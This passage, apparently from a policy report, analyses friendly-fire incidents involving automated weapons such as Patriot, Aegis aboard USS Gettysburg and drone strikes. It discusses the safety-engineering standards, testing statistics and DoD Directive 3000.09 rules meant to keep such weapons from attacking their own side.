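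If e is one in 1,000 and c is 90 percent, the first part is one in 10,000. If h is five in 10,000, the total is six in 10,000, and most of the remaining attacks begin with human mistakes. Improving the operator's ability to catch the machine's errors would prevent few of those.

The comparison offers some evidence that training and rules can push crews towards different mistakes, but it does not show which service has the safer approach. It rests on a few incidents with different causes, and nobody has published how many friendly aircraft each system tracked without attacking them. A Patriot crew and a cruiser's crew also differ in size, surroundings and the kind of threat they face. Kahn and colleagues published the comparison in November 2024, a month before another serious human failure involving Aegis, aboard the Gettysburg.

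### The A-10 attacks and the Predator strike

In the two A-10 attacks of March 2003 described earlier, the pilots chose the targets, flew close enough to look at them and could hold fire at any time. Automatic target selection played almost no part in either attack.

Near Basra, the pilots did what a good supervisor of an automatic weapon should do. They noticed the orange on the convoy, which correctly suggested that it was friendly, and asked their controller about friendly forces. The controller's information was independent of theirs but wrong, and they gave it more weight than what they could see.

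At Nasiriyah, the pilots wrongly believed from the start that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. Each new attack was a chance to notice the mistake, but they had no new information about who was below, and looking again at people they already thought were hostile was not an independent check.

Distance can make the problem worse, even if it gives the operator more time and less personal danger. In April 2011 a missile from an American Predator drone killed a US Marine and a Navy medic in the Sangin district of Afghanistan. Marines on the ground had mistaken them for Taliban fighters. The crew was steering the drone from the United States, and analysts at another American base were watching its video. According to the Los Angeles Times' coverage of the Pentagon's investigation that year, the analysts were uncertain whether the men were enemy fighters, but the Marines who wanted the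 strike did not know this.

Many people were in a position to help prevent the Predator strike, and some of them had noticed the problem, but they had no dependable way to get their doubts to the people who could act on them. The drone's sensors and controls worked, and the pilot did not need to overrule a computer. A rule that a human must approve every strike would have changed nothing, because several humans were already involved in the decision.

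### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg shootdown is the best recent test of human judgment with a modern automatic air-defence system. The cruiser's screens showed the returning F/A-18s only as "unknown", and the crew themselves concluded that they were missiles.

Several of the crew's independent sources of information were impaired. Besides the failed IFF, a helicopter landing had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar, and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead had a fault. The Aviationist reports these problems and adds that the watch was changing shift as the jets returned. It also states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it reports. The investigation's text, as quoted by The War Zone, lists the "deficient condition" of IFF and other equipment among the circumstances that made the decision imprudent. The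 equipment failures probably contributed, but the investigators do not seem to have thought they excused the captain.

The crew's preparation had been weak too. The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group, but it had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut their planned ten-day exercise together to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and members of its watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The captain was surprised to hear that strike jets had been reassigned to defend the ships, and he called his superiors to object. He had noticed that the plan was changing, but that did not help his team work out where the jets were.

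According to Air Force Times, the investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This resembles an automation error of omission, because the crew seems to have relied on the equipment to identify any friendly forces, rather than followed a wrong hostile label. Operators can depend too much on one output of a system even if they don't blindly trust another.

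The events after the launch show how hard it can be to stop an attack. At 11.25 p.m. GMT the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if those calls came from someone other than the battle watch captain.

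The cruiser had fired both missiles by 11.26. An order after five minutes was therefore too late to protect the second jet, which survived only because the missile missed. A stop command is useful only if someone can recognise the mistake, give the order and have the crew carry it out while the missile is still in flight. In this case they would have had about a minute.

The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives, and it removed the captain in January 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command says it has taken "appropriate accountability actions", but the public version of the investigation leaves out the punishments and many of the conclusions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Navy has changed how a watch team must check an unknown aircraft before firing.

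### The F-15Es over Kuwait

A pilot with a direct view of the targets may have shot down the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026. US Central Command's first statement blamed Kuwaiti air defences without specifying the weapon. People familiar with the incident later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible and that a ground-launched missile was no longer the leading theory. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

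The most recent official information is less specific. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reported in September that data from the US Congressional Research Service list the three jets as friendly-fire losses. This confirms that the jets were lost to friendly fire, but the account of the Kuwaiti F/A-18 still comes from anonymous sources describing preliminary information, so it needs some caution.

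If the account is right, the pilot should have had two checks. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot on an air-defence mission first sends an IFF query and then, if there is no friendly reply, identifies the aircraft by eye. Because all six crew members survived, he inferred that the missiles were probably heat-seekers fired from behind. A pilot behind a large twin-engined fighter at about seven in the morning would normally be able to see that it was not a drone. But the former pilot was not involved in the incident and was reasoning from its outcome.

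The most plausible explanation for such a mistake is that the pilot expected to see an enemy. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait, and the Kuwaiti military said it had confronted several hostile targets around dawn. These events could make a pilot quicker to see an enemy and less willing to take a second look. They do not explain why the usual identification steps did not prevent the mistake, and the public evidence does not show whether the pilot carried out those steps.

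Whoever shot down the three F-15Es almost certainly did not judge each jet independently. If a pilot had a one-in-1,000 chance of mistaking a friendly jet for an enemy and judged each one independently, the probability of three mistakes in a row would be one in a billion. Once the attacker had decided that one jet was hostile, the others probably looked like part of the same attack. The same applies to the two missiles from the Gettysburg. Requiring human approval for each shot therefore gives less protection than it would if each approval were an independent judgment.

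### The attacks that operators prevented

All of these cases are failures, so they cannot show how often operators catch a machine's mistake. Suppose the public record contains ten attacks on friendly forces that began with such a mistake. The record would look the same whether operators had caught 90 of 100 mistakes or one of 11, although the catch rate is 90 percent in the first case and about 9 percent in the second.

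The limited evidence on near misses is similarly ambiguous. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* quotes a specialist who said that near misses happen "all the time" as operators try to work out quickly what they are seeing on a screen. If he is right, people may be catching many mistakes, but crews also often come close to attacking the wrong target. He gives no numbers for either.

In most near misses that become public, the operator had already fired. The American MQ-9 that the frigate Hessen attacked in 2024 survived because of an unspecified "technical error" with the missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*. A German defence ministry spokesman said it became clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile. The second F/A-18 in the Red Sea also survived after being fired on, so neither case is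 evidence of a successful human check.

The closest thing to a documented success in these cases is the third F/A-18 that the cruiser Gettysburg targeted but never fired at. Someone may have recognised the mistake and stopped the attack, or the jet may have moved out of the engagement for some other reason. Public accounts of the investigation do not explain what happened, so there is not enough evidence to credit an operator with saving the jet.

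Prevented attacks leave few traces. Nothing is damaged and nobody is hurt, so the event falls outside definitions of friendly fire that require death, injury or damage. An operator who waits may see a "hostile" label change to "friendly" a few seconds later and have no reason to write anything down. Reporting a near miss can also mean admitting that one almost fired on friendly forces. If someone does file a report, the military may classify it because it describes how a weapon fails.

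Even a reported near miss can stay hidden for a long time. Accounts from one of the aircrews the Gettysburg targeted reached social media months before the Navy released its investigation. The investigators found that this crew, whose jet had been destroyed, was upset because it saw no action to prevent a repeat and little accountability. A crew that a careful operator spared would probably never know it had been in danger.

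Armed forces could learn more by recording every track in combat that someone labelled hostile and later changed to friendly, along with who changed it, when and on what evidence. These records would miss mistakes that nobody noticed, but they would show what information operators were using when they correctly changed a label. Armed forces could also insert false hostile labels into exercises without telling the crews. This would directly measure how often crews catch false labels, though only when they are safe and probably suspect a test.

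## Engineering a weapon not to attack its own side

Engineers can make some mistakes impossible, which leaves fewer for operators to catch. The American armed forces look for dangerous design faults with a method called system safety, which they apply to all their equipment, from vehicles to buildings. It covers attacks on friendly forces as well as crashes, fires and explosions.

### Rating the risk

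The main document is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually cited as MIL-STD-882E. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists an amendment from September 2023. The standard defines a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or damage, and a hazard as a condition that could lead to one. Fratricide is a mishap under this definition. One hazard behind the Tornado shootdown was that the profile used to identify missiles was so broad that a descending jet fitted it. Engineers can correct such a profile before anyone is hurt.

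Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability. Severity runs from Negligible, for minor injuries or losses under $100,000, to Catastrophic, for a death or a loss of at least $10 million. Probability runs from Improbable to Frequent, with a separate level for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of Low, Medium, Serious or High.

The probability depends on whether engineers count shootdowns per Patriot unit or per friendly flight. The United States had up to 40 Patriot units in Iraq in 2003, so two shootdowns are one for every 20 units. Slides from a 2005 conference of NDIA, an American defence-industry association, give the numerical bands from the previous edition of the standard. One in 20 counts as Probable, which makes the risk High. The same shootdowns are one per 20,500 friendly flights, which counts as Remote and lowers the risk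 to Serious. The bands were meant for an individual weapon over its whole life, so the per-unit rating is the right one, even though it covers only one short war.

The matrix also helps explain why cheap drones get little attention. If a force constantly shoots down its own $500 drones, the mishap is Frequent but Negligible. That is a Medium risk, the same as a fatal shootdown with odds below one in a million.

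Probability is of little use for rating software. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from the records of similar valves, but a new program has no such history. The standard instead rates software by the severity of a possible mishap and by how much control the software has over the hardware. If a fault could kill someone, software that can fire by itself needs the strictest checks, including an analysis of its code. Software that needs a person or another system to complete the command can go without the code analysis, but only if the crew has redundant sources of safety information.

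The crew had to approve the shot at the Tornado, but they had almost no other source of information to check the software against. Counting such a crew as an independent check would mean inspecting the software less thoroughly than necessary.

### Design before training

The standard ranks the ways to reduce a risk, starting with the most effective:

1. Remove the hazard by choosing a different design.
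2. Change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe.
3. Add a device that interrupts the mishap.
4. Add a warning.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

IFF can belong to either of two levels, depending on how the weapon uses the reply. It is a device that interrupts the mishap if the software blocks firing at any track that has given a valid reply, and a warning if the reply only changes a symbol on the screen, which someone must then notice. Return corridors are procedures, so they rank last, although they are among the few safeguards that work for a jet with a dead transponder.

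Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could kill someone. Patriot's developers came close to doing this when they left operators to catch the system's known classification errors, and the Army then failed to train them for that task.

Engineers can rarely remove the hazard completely, since a weapon that could never hit a friendly vehicle would probably be of little use. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in Directive 3000.09, where minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Officials can accept the remaining risk, but if it is Serious or High, a representative of the future users must agree first. A weapon with a known risk of fratricide can therefore enter service with its safety documentation complete.

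### The precepts for unmanned systems

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) adds "precepts", safety goals that engineers can meet in different ways. It lists firing on unintended targets as one of nine top-level mishaps. It also warns that an operator who relies on a machine to tell friends from enemies may trust it too much and cause a fratricide.

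These precepts matter most for friendly forces:

| Subject | Wording in the 2007 guide | Cause of fratricide it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly forces nearby | "safely operate within combined and joint operational environments" | Poor coordination between services or allies |
| Arming | Weapons "loaded and/or energized as late as possible in the operational sequence" | Malfunction or an accidental command |
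| Firing | "a minimum of two independent and unique validated messages in the proper sequence" | One faulty signal or one wrong action |
| Authority | "only respond to fulfill valid commands from the authorized entity(ies)" | Takeover by an enemy or an unauthorised user |
| Lost link | "transition to a pre-determined and expected state and mode" | Loss of control |
| Abort | "abort operations and return the system to a safe state, if possible" | A mistake that someone notices in time |

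The guide allows a machine to be an "authorized entity", so a computer could in principle send both firing messages, although they should not both come from the vehicle that carries the weapon. A check of more than 115 policy documents found that 12 of the precepts, including those on late arming, aborting and the two firing messages, appeared in neither departmental nor service policy.

The guide excludes missiles and defines an unmanned system as one designed to return or be recoverable. It is therefore unclear whether the guide covers one-way attack drones, which have become some of the most common unmanned weapons.

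Later NDIA slides listed gaps in the 2007 guide, including a lack of advice on analysing AI and verifying autonomous functions. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) replaced it. The new guide has 12 operational precepts instead of five, and it separates a "command entity", who must be human, from a "control entity", which may be software. It also covers "perverse instantiation", in which a system causes unintended harm in order to complete its mission. For example, a drone ordered to destroy every radar in an area might destroy a friendly one. Programmes may depart from the precepts, but they should document the reason and get approval for the added risk.

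### What the design measures do and cost

**Limits on area, time and target type.** A weapon that searches a smaller area meets fewer friendly vehicles. LOCAAS, the flying weapon that the Pentagon declined to field, was designed to search 62 square miles. If there is one friendly vehicle for every ten square miles and the weapon mistakes one in 100 for a target, it has about a 6 percent chance of attacking at least one friendly vehicle over the whole area, and a 1 percent chance if it searches only ten square miles. But if the enemy launcher could be anywhere in the original area, the smaller search has only a 16 percent chance of covering it.

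A time limit protects friendly troops who arrive after launch, but it also prevents the weapon from waiting for an enemy who hides. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot finish within its limits must end the engagement or request operator input, which requires a working communications link. Limits on target type prevent the weapon from mistaking one kind of object for another, such as a ship for a submarine, but they don't help when both sides use the same tank.

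**No-fire zones.** A weapon can store areas where it must not attack, which protects friendly forces whose position is known, but also any enemies inside those areas. Such a zone could have prevented the strike near Kandahar, where a soldier accidentally sent his own coordinates as the target. The software would only have needed to reject a target that matched the sender's position. But troops about to be overrun sometimes call for fire very close to themselves, so they would need a way to override the block.

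No-fire zones also depend on navigation. If a drone loses GPS and its estimated position drifts by one metre per second, a 500-metre safety margin around friendly troops will be gone in just over eight minutes. A drone that loses GPS should therefore stop attacking or enlarge its no-fire zones as it becomes less certain of its position.

**Blocked firing sectors.** A gun mount can have a switch or metal stop that prevents it from firing in certain directions, usually at the gun's own vehicle or ship. The block works even if the computer has chosen the wrong target, but an enemy missile may come from a direction in which the gun can't fire. Engineers can lose a safety feature without noticing when they move a gun from a crewed vehicle to an unmanned one. The 2007 guide gives the example of a mechanical safety catch that an operator used to check by hand.

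Requiring separate commands to arm and fire a weapon helps against malfunctions and slips, because one bad signal cannot fire it. It does little against misidentification, since an operator who believes a friendly jet is a missile will send both commands. It also delays firing and makes an unmanned vehicle depend on a communications link.

If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, readying a launcher in effect commanded it to fire. A design that required a new firing command after the launcher became ready would have given the crew the pause their commanders wanted. It would also have made automatic mode slower against real ballistic missiles.

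**Behaviour after a lost link.** Designers can program a drone that loses its link to return, land, circle, destroy itself or continue. Each choice prevents some accidents and causes others. Ukraine's lost Switchblade 600 worked as intended when friendly jamming cut its link, but nearby units did not know that it would circle near their positions. The precept's word "expected" should therefore cover what neighbouring troops expect as well as what the operator expects.

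Making a weapon stop attacking when it loses its communications link is a serious military disadvantage, because an enemy can then end the mission by jamming. Even ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stricter rules for military AI, calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. A weapon that keeps attacking without a link is more useful against an enemy who jams, but its operators can't call it back while the link is down.

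**Abort and self-neutralisation.** An abort command can stop a mistaken attack from almost any cause, as long as someone notices the mistake while the weapon can still respond. It needs a communications link, and an enemy who learned to imitate the command could switch the weapon off. A self-neutralising weapon disarms or destroys itself after a set time or a failure. This protects troops who later enter the area, but the force loses a munition that might still have hit a target. A drone that returns with its weapon still armed can also kill the people who collect it, so the 2007 guide tells crews to treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they have verified otherwise.

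### Three guns that hit friendly forces

Few fratricides involve a simple mechanical or aiming fault, so three incidents with automatic guns are useful tests of these measures.

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was two to three miles from the battleship USS Missouri when an Iraqi anti-ship missile approached. The Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx, a fast-firing gun meant to destroy incoming missiles, was in an automatic mode and fired at the chaff. According to a later Pentagon account, four rounds hit the Missouri. Because the gun was aiming at the chaff, an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply from the Missouri would not have changed its target.

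A blocked firing sector could have helped. The Missouri was about 270 metres long, so at that distance it took up at most three to five degrees of the Jarrett's horizon. Blocking that arc, with some margin, would have left only a small gap in the frigate's defence. But both ships were moving, so a fixed metal stop would have been useless. The gun's computer would have needed the battleship's current position, so the safeguard would have depended on the same kind of data that failed in other cases.

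In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun during an exercise in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire while the A-6 was still within the gun's engagement range.

Limiting the gun to fast aerial objects would not have protected the A-6, which was itself a fast aerial object. The two-message precept is a better solution if the second message comes from outside the ship. The gun could have stayed locked until the A-6's crew reported that they were clear. This would have been almost no trouble in an exercise, but in combat few friendly pilots have time to send such a message to every ship.

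The deadliest of the three incidents happened in October 2007 at Lohatlha, South Africa, when a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an army exercise and killed nine soldiers. Journalists at first suspected the gun's computer, but a military inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. Public accounts still differ on the cause.

The disagreement over the cause matters more for repairing the gun than for protecting the people beside it. If a mechanical part failed, better software would not have stopped the gun. A strong physical stop that kept the barrel from turning towards the other gun crews could have worked whether the fault was in the mechanics or the software, as could moving those crews out of the gun's reach. Both measures restrict how soldiers can deploy the guns. A rule about loading late would have helped less, because the gun had to be loaded at some point in a live-fire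 exercise.

### Unsafe commands

Engineers traditionally analyse safety by asking which parts might break and what would happen if they did. This works for a jammed gun, but it can miss an accident in which every part works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. McCarthy's study of the Tornado shootdown used a related method for investigating accidents.

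An STPA team first decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a friendly pilot. It then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, including commanders, operators and software, and of the information that each one receives. For every command, the team asks how it could be unsafe. There are four basic possibilities, all of which fit incidents already described:

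| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary command | No cease-fire order from the Gettysburg's battle watch captain for almost five minutes |
| Someone gives a command that causes harm | The Patriot crew's decision to fire at the Tornado |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order to fire before the A-6 was clear |
| An action stops too soon or continues too long | Repeated A-10 attacks at Nasiriyah |

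Finally, the team looks for reasons someone might give each unsafe command. The Patriot director in the F/A-18 case, for example, may not have known which mode the computers were in. A team could therefore require a design feature such as a prominent warning or a lock that stops crews from readying a launcher while the computers are in automatic mode.

STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is, so engineers still have to decide which problems on a long list to fix first. It also depends on the team imagining the right situations. Finding an unsafe command is much easier after an accident, and the examples in the table all rely on hindsight.

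### How many tests would be enough

A weapon can pass a large test of its safeguards and still be dangerous, because attacks on friendly forces are rare compared with encounters.

Let p be the chance that a weapon attacks a friendly aircraft in one encounter. The chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need this chance to be at most 5 percent. The required number of trials is therefore

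n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p when p is small. For p = 1/20,500, n is about 61,400. At 20 test flights a day, this would take more than eight years.

Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 was one in 20,500 coalition flights, and its rate per encounter was higher. Even so, a cheaper test would prove little, as the table shows.

| Trials without an error | Rate that testers can rule out with 95% confidence | Friends attacked in 41,000 encounters at that rate |
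|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | About 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 123 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,339 | 12 |
| 61,400 | 1 in 20,500 | 2 |

One error raises the number of trials needed from 61,400 to about 97,000. Even a weapon with a true error rate of one in 205,000, ten times better than required, would have a 26 percent chance of at least one error in 61,400 trials. Showing a rate below one in a million, which MIL-STD-882E generally associates with the Improbable level, would take about three million trials without an error.

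The trials also have to be independent and resemble combat. Flying the same jet past the same radar 61,400 times in good weather would show very little about a damaged jet in a crowded sky. Simulations can provide millions of cheap trials, but they include only the situations and faults that their designers put in. *Trust or Bust*, a literature review (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), concludes that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and combat brings unexpected situations.

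Engineers can analyse the code, test each component and deliberately create the situations most likely to cause errors. Fifty trials with broken transponders, late position reports and jets diving towards a base may reveal more faults than thousands of ordinary flights. These trials help engineers correct the weapon, but they do not show how often it will make mistakes in service.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

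Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at CNAS, describes a further problem in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). Copies of the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas different people tend to make different ones. A fault, a hacker or an unfamiliar situation could therefore turn many weapons on friendly forces at once, which he calls "mass fratricide".

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking friendly forces on a mission. If the failures are independent, the army should expect one such attack, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the failures instead come from a shared fault that some unusual condition triggers on one mission day in 1,000, the average is still one attack per mission day, but all 1,000 drones attack friendly forces on the day the fault is triggered.

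Shared faults also weaken backups. Two independent checks that each miss 1 percent of errors will both miss only one error in 10,000. If a tenth of each check's failures have a shared cause, both checks will miss about 11 in 10,000. Under the 2007 safety guide, designers should minimise such "common cause failures", but this can require a second sensor or separately written software, which adds cost and weight and may be unaffordable for a cheap drone.

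Shared software also makes test results harder to interpret. A thousand drones flying together in the same weather do not provide 1,000 independent trials of their common software. Scharre's contrast with people needs some caution, because people with the same training can also share a weakness, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. One advantage of software is that engineers can correct every copy with a single update, if they find the fault and the update reaches the weapons.

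### Why operators find faults too late

Many safety decisions are made long before a weapon is tested. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions occur at the concept stage. The armed forces often buy software under the waterfall model, in which a contractor completes the requirements, design, coding and testing in that order. Operators usually see the product near the end, when major changes are slow and expensive.

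Ding argues that late feedback leads to accidents in three ways. Contractors build confusing controls, contractors fail to learn how crews will use the system, and the armed forces leave known faults in place because fixing them would cost too much. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

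The clearest example of the second problem, though not a fratricide, occurred in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

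Ding tests the theory on the Vincennes, the Patriot fratricides, the collision of the destroyer USS John McCain in 2017 and the software that helped to manage the Kabul airlift in 2021. The airlift software succeeded because its developers worked in short cycles and responded to users. The evidence is only suggestive, because three of the four cases are accidents and the successful one was not a weapon. The theory fits Patriot well, since Hawley had reached a similar conclusion from inside the Army.

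Ding's remedy conflicts with the testing calculation. Frequent updates let operators report faults early, but each update creates a slightly different weapon, to which earlier error-free trials may no longer apply. For example, Patriot's Mode 5 upgrade performed worse than the version it replaced. One compromise is to keep the code that blocks a shot small, separate and mostly unchanged, while updating the target-recognition code more often. Testers could then concentrate on whether the block still works. This would not protect a friendly unit that the blocking code has no information about.

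### Testing AI-enabled weapons in 2025 and 2026

Machine learning makes these problems worse because engineers train the software on examples instead of writing every rule. ARI argued in April 2026 that such software can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from its training data. It contrasted this with Patriot and Aegis, whose rules engineers can trace after an accident. Even when the rules are traceable, investigators can lack data about what happened, as they did after the F/A-18 shootdown.

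The Department of Defense requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour and to check that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI-enabled weapon with new data. After a software change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work. Directive 3000.09 also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not itself set a maximum rate of attacks on friendly forces, which testers would need in order to calculate how many trials are enough.

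In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered cuts that would roughly halve the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that had reported the faults in Mode 5. In January 2026 his department published a strategy calling for AI to be adopted at "wartime speed". Faster adoption could involve operators earlier, as Ding recommends, but it leaves a smaller office less time to examine each version.

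ARI wants Congress to require certification before the government awards a contract. Suppliers would have to document their tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. This would force them to disclose faults while there is still time to redesign the weapon. A similar record for Patriot might have warned crews that it could mistake an aircraft for a missile. But a certificate issued before the contract would cover an early version of the software, so the armed forces would have to update it as the weapon changed. The certificate would also need results from tests with friendly vehicles and aircraft present, because a high score for finding enemy targets does not show how often the weapon attacks its own side.

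## What doctrine and policy require

A weapon's design limits what it can attack, but commanders decide where to use it, who else is allowed nearby and how sure a crew must be before firing. Armies write rules for these decisions into doctrine. The United States also has Directive 3000.09 for autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon was supposed to revise in 2026.

### Measures older than drones

Long before small drones came into use, American field manuals described how to prevent fratricide using little more than maps, radios and planning. Leaders had to know where neighbouring units were, agree on lines that nobody would fire across without asking, rehearse the plan, control when air-defence crews could fire, and estimate the risk beforehand. Current publications, such as Joint Publication 3-09 on fire support and Joint Publication 3-01 on air and missile threats, still contain many of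 these measures.

These measures rely on people who can hear about a change of plan and act on it, so an unmanned weapon needs a substitute for each measure.

| Measure | What soldiers do | What an unmanned weapon needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared positions | Report by radio and mark a map | Reports with a time on them, and a limit on how old they may be |
| Boundaries and fire-control lines | Ask the neighbouring unit before firing across | Coordinates in its software, and a way to receive changes |
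| Rehearsals | Walk through the plan together | A simulated mission that includes the planned friendly routes |
| Weapons-control orders | Change how sure they must be before firing | A software mode that matches each order |
| Risk assessment | Score factors such as visibility and fatigue | Checks on its link, its data and its software version |

A boundary divides the ground between two units, and neither may normally fire across it without the other's agreement. A restrictive fire line applies the same rule to two friendly forces moving towards each other. By contrast, artillery may fire beyond a coordinated fire line without asking again.

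All of these lines move as troops advance, and a munition already in the air can receive a change only by radio. If a headquarters moves a line while 20 munitions are flying, and each has a 95 percent chance of receiving the update, the chance that all 20 receive it is only 36 percent. Any munition that misses the update may treat troops who have crossed the old line as being in enemy territory. A munition could stop attacking whenever it can't confirm that its lines are current, but then an enemy could stop it by jamming.

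Coding a line into software does not make it correct. At Nasiriyah in 2003, a Marine company did not know that a sister company had crossed the bridge to the north. A drone programmed with only the information that company had would also have lacked the sister company's position.

In a rehearsal, soldiers learn where everyone else will be. To rehearse an unmanned weapon's mission, engineers would have to load the routes of friendly forces into a simulation, run the mission and look for moments when the weapon could attack its own side. The crew still needs an ordinary rehearsal, because the Gettysburg's watch team, for example, would not have learned from a software test how the jets would return.

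Weapons-control orders set how much evidence air-defence crews need before firing. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" is the hardest to automate, because most identification methods are better at confirming friends than enemies. "Weapons free" is easy to automate, but where friendly drones carry no IFF, the system would in effect shoot at every drone, including friendly ones.

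Even under "weapons hold", a crew may fire in self-defence. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was coming at them, so the order would have allowed them to fire. An army could drop this exception for an unmanned launcher with nobody nearby, but it would lose more launchers.

Older manuals included fratricide risk worksheets on which a leader scored each factor and added up the points. Adding works badly for an unmanned weapon because, on a worksheet with 20 factors, a dead radio link changes the total by only a few points, and good weather can offset them. It would be better to require a few conditions, such as a working link and recent data on friendly positions, and stop the mission if any one of them is not met.

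### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was meant "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, and the 2023 version states its purpose in nearly the same words. The defence news site Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24. The additions included ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons.

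The 2012 definition referred to a weapon that acts without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 definition shortens this to "an operator", but the meaning is the same because the newer text defines an operator as a person.

The 2023 version also dropped a 2012 requirement that is more relevant to friendly fire. Under it, designers had to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform would not choose new targets after losing communications. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect, since an operator must select the targets, but designers no longer have an explicit rule for lost communications.

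The best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may satisfy the requirement even if the weapon then picks each target itself. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

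Public statements can sound stricter than the directive. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The directive does not guarantee this, and the official did not define "critical".

The rules on controls are more concrete. They require the interface to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot interface that met this standard might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, if Hawley is right that the tactical director was unaware of the batteries' mode.

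The armed services must also certify that operators have had suitable training and periodically review that training and the accompanying doctrine. The directive does not set a minimum number of training hours or a passing score, so crews could complete the scheduled training without reaching the required performance, as happened in the Army's Patriot test of 2006.

Before a weapon enters formal development, the directive requires reviewers to check that its design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The words "fratricide" and "friendly" do not appear in the directive's requirements. "Non-targets" covers both civilian buses and friendly tanks, so a developer could collect good evidence about the risk to buses and little about the risk to tanks, even though a friendly tank is much more likely to look like something the weapon is meant to attack.

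### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

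The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones, again targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

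Patriot and Aegis, as the Army and Navy normally use them, fit the exemption for defending bases and ships. Patriot, the automatic weapon with the best-documented record of shooting down friendly aircraft, would therefore not need the extra review. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because defenders facing a massed attack have little choice but to automate, and the services have decades of experience with these systems. The services must still test exempt weapons and check that they are lawful, but restricting a weapon to equipment targets does not protect the crews of friendly aircraft.

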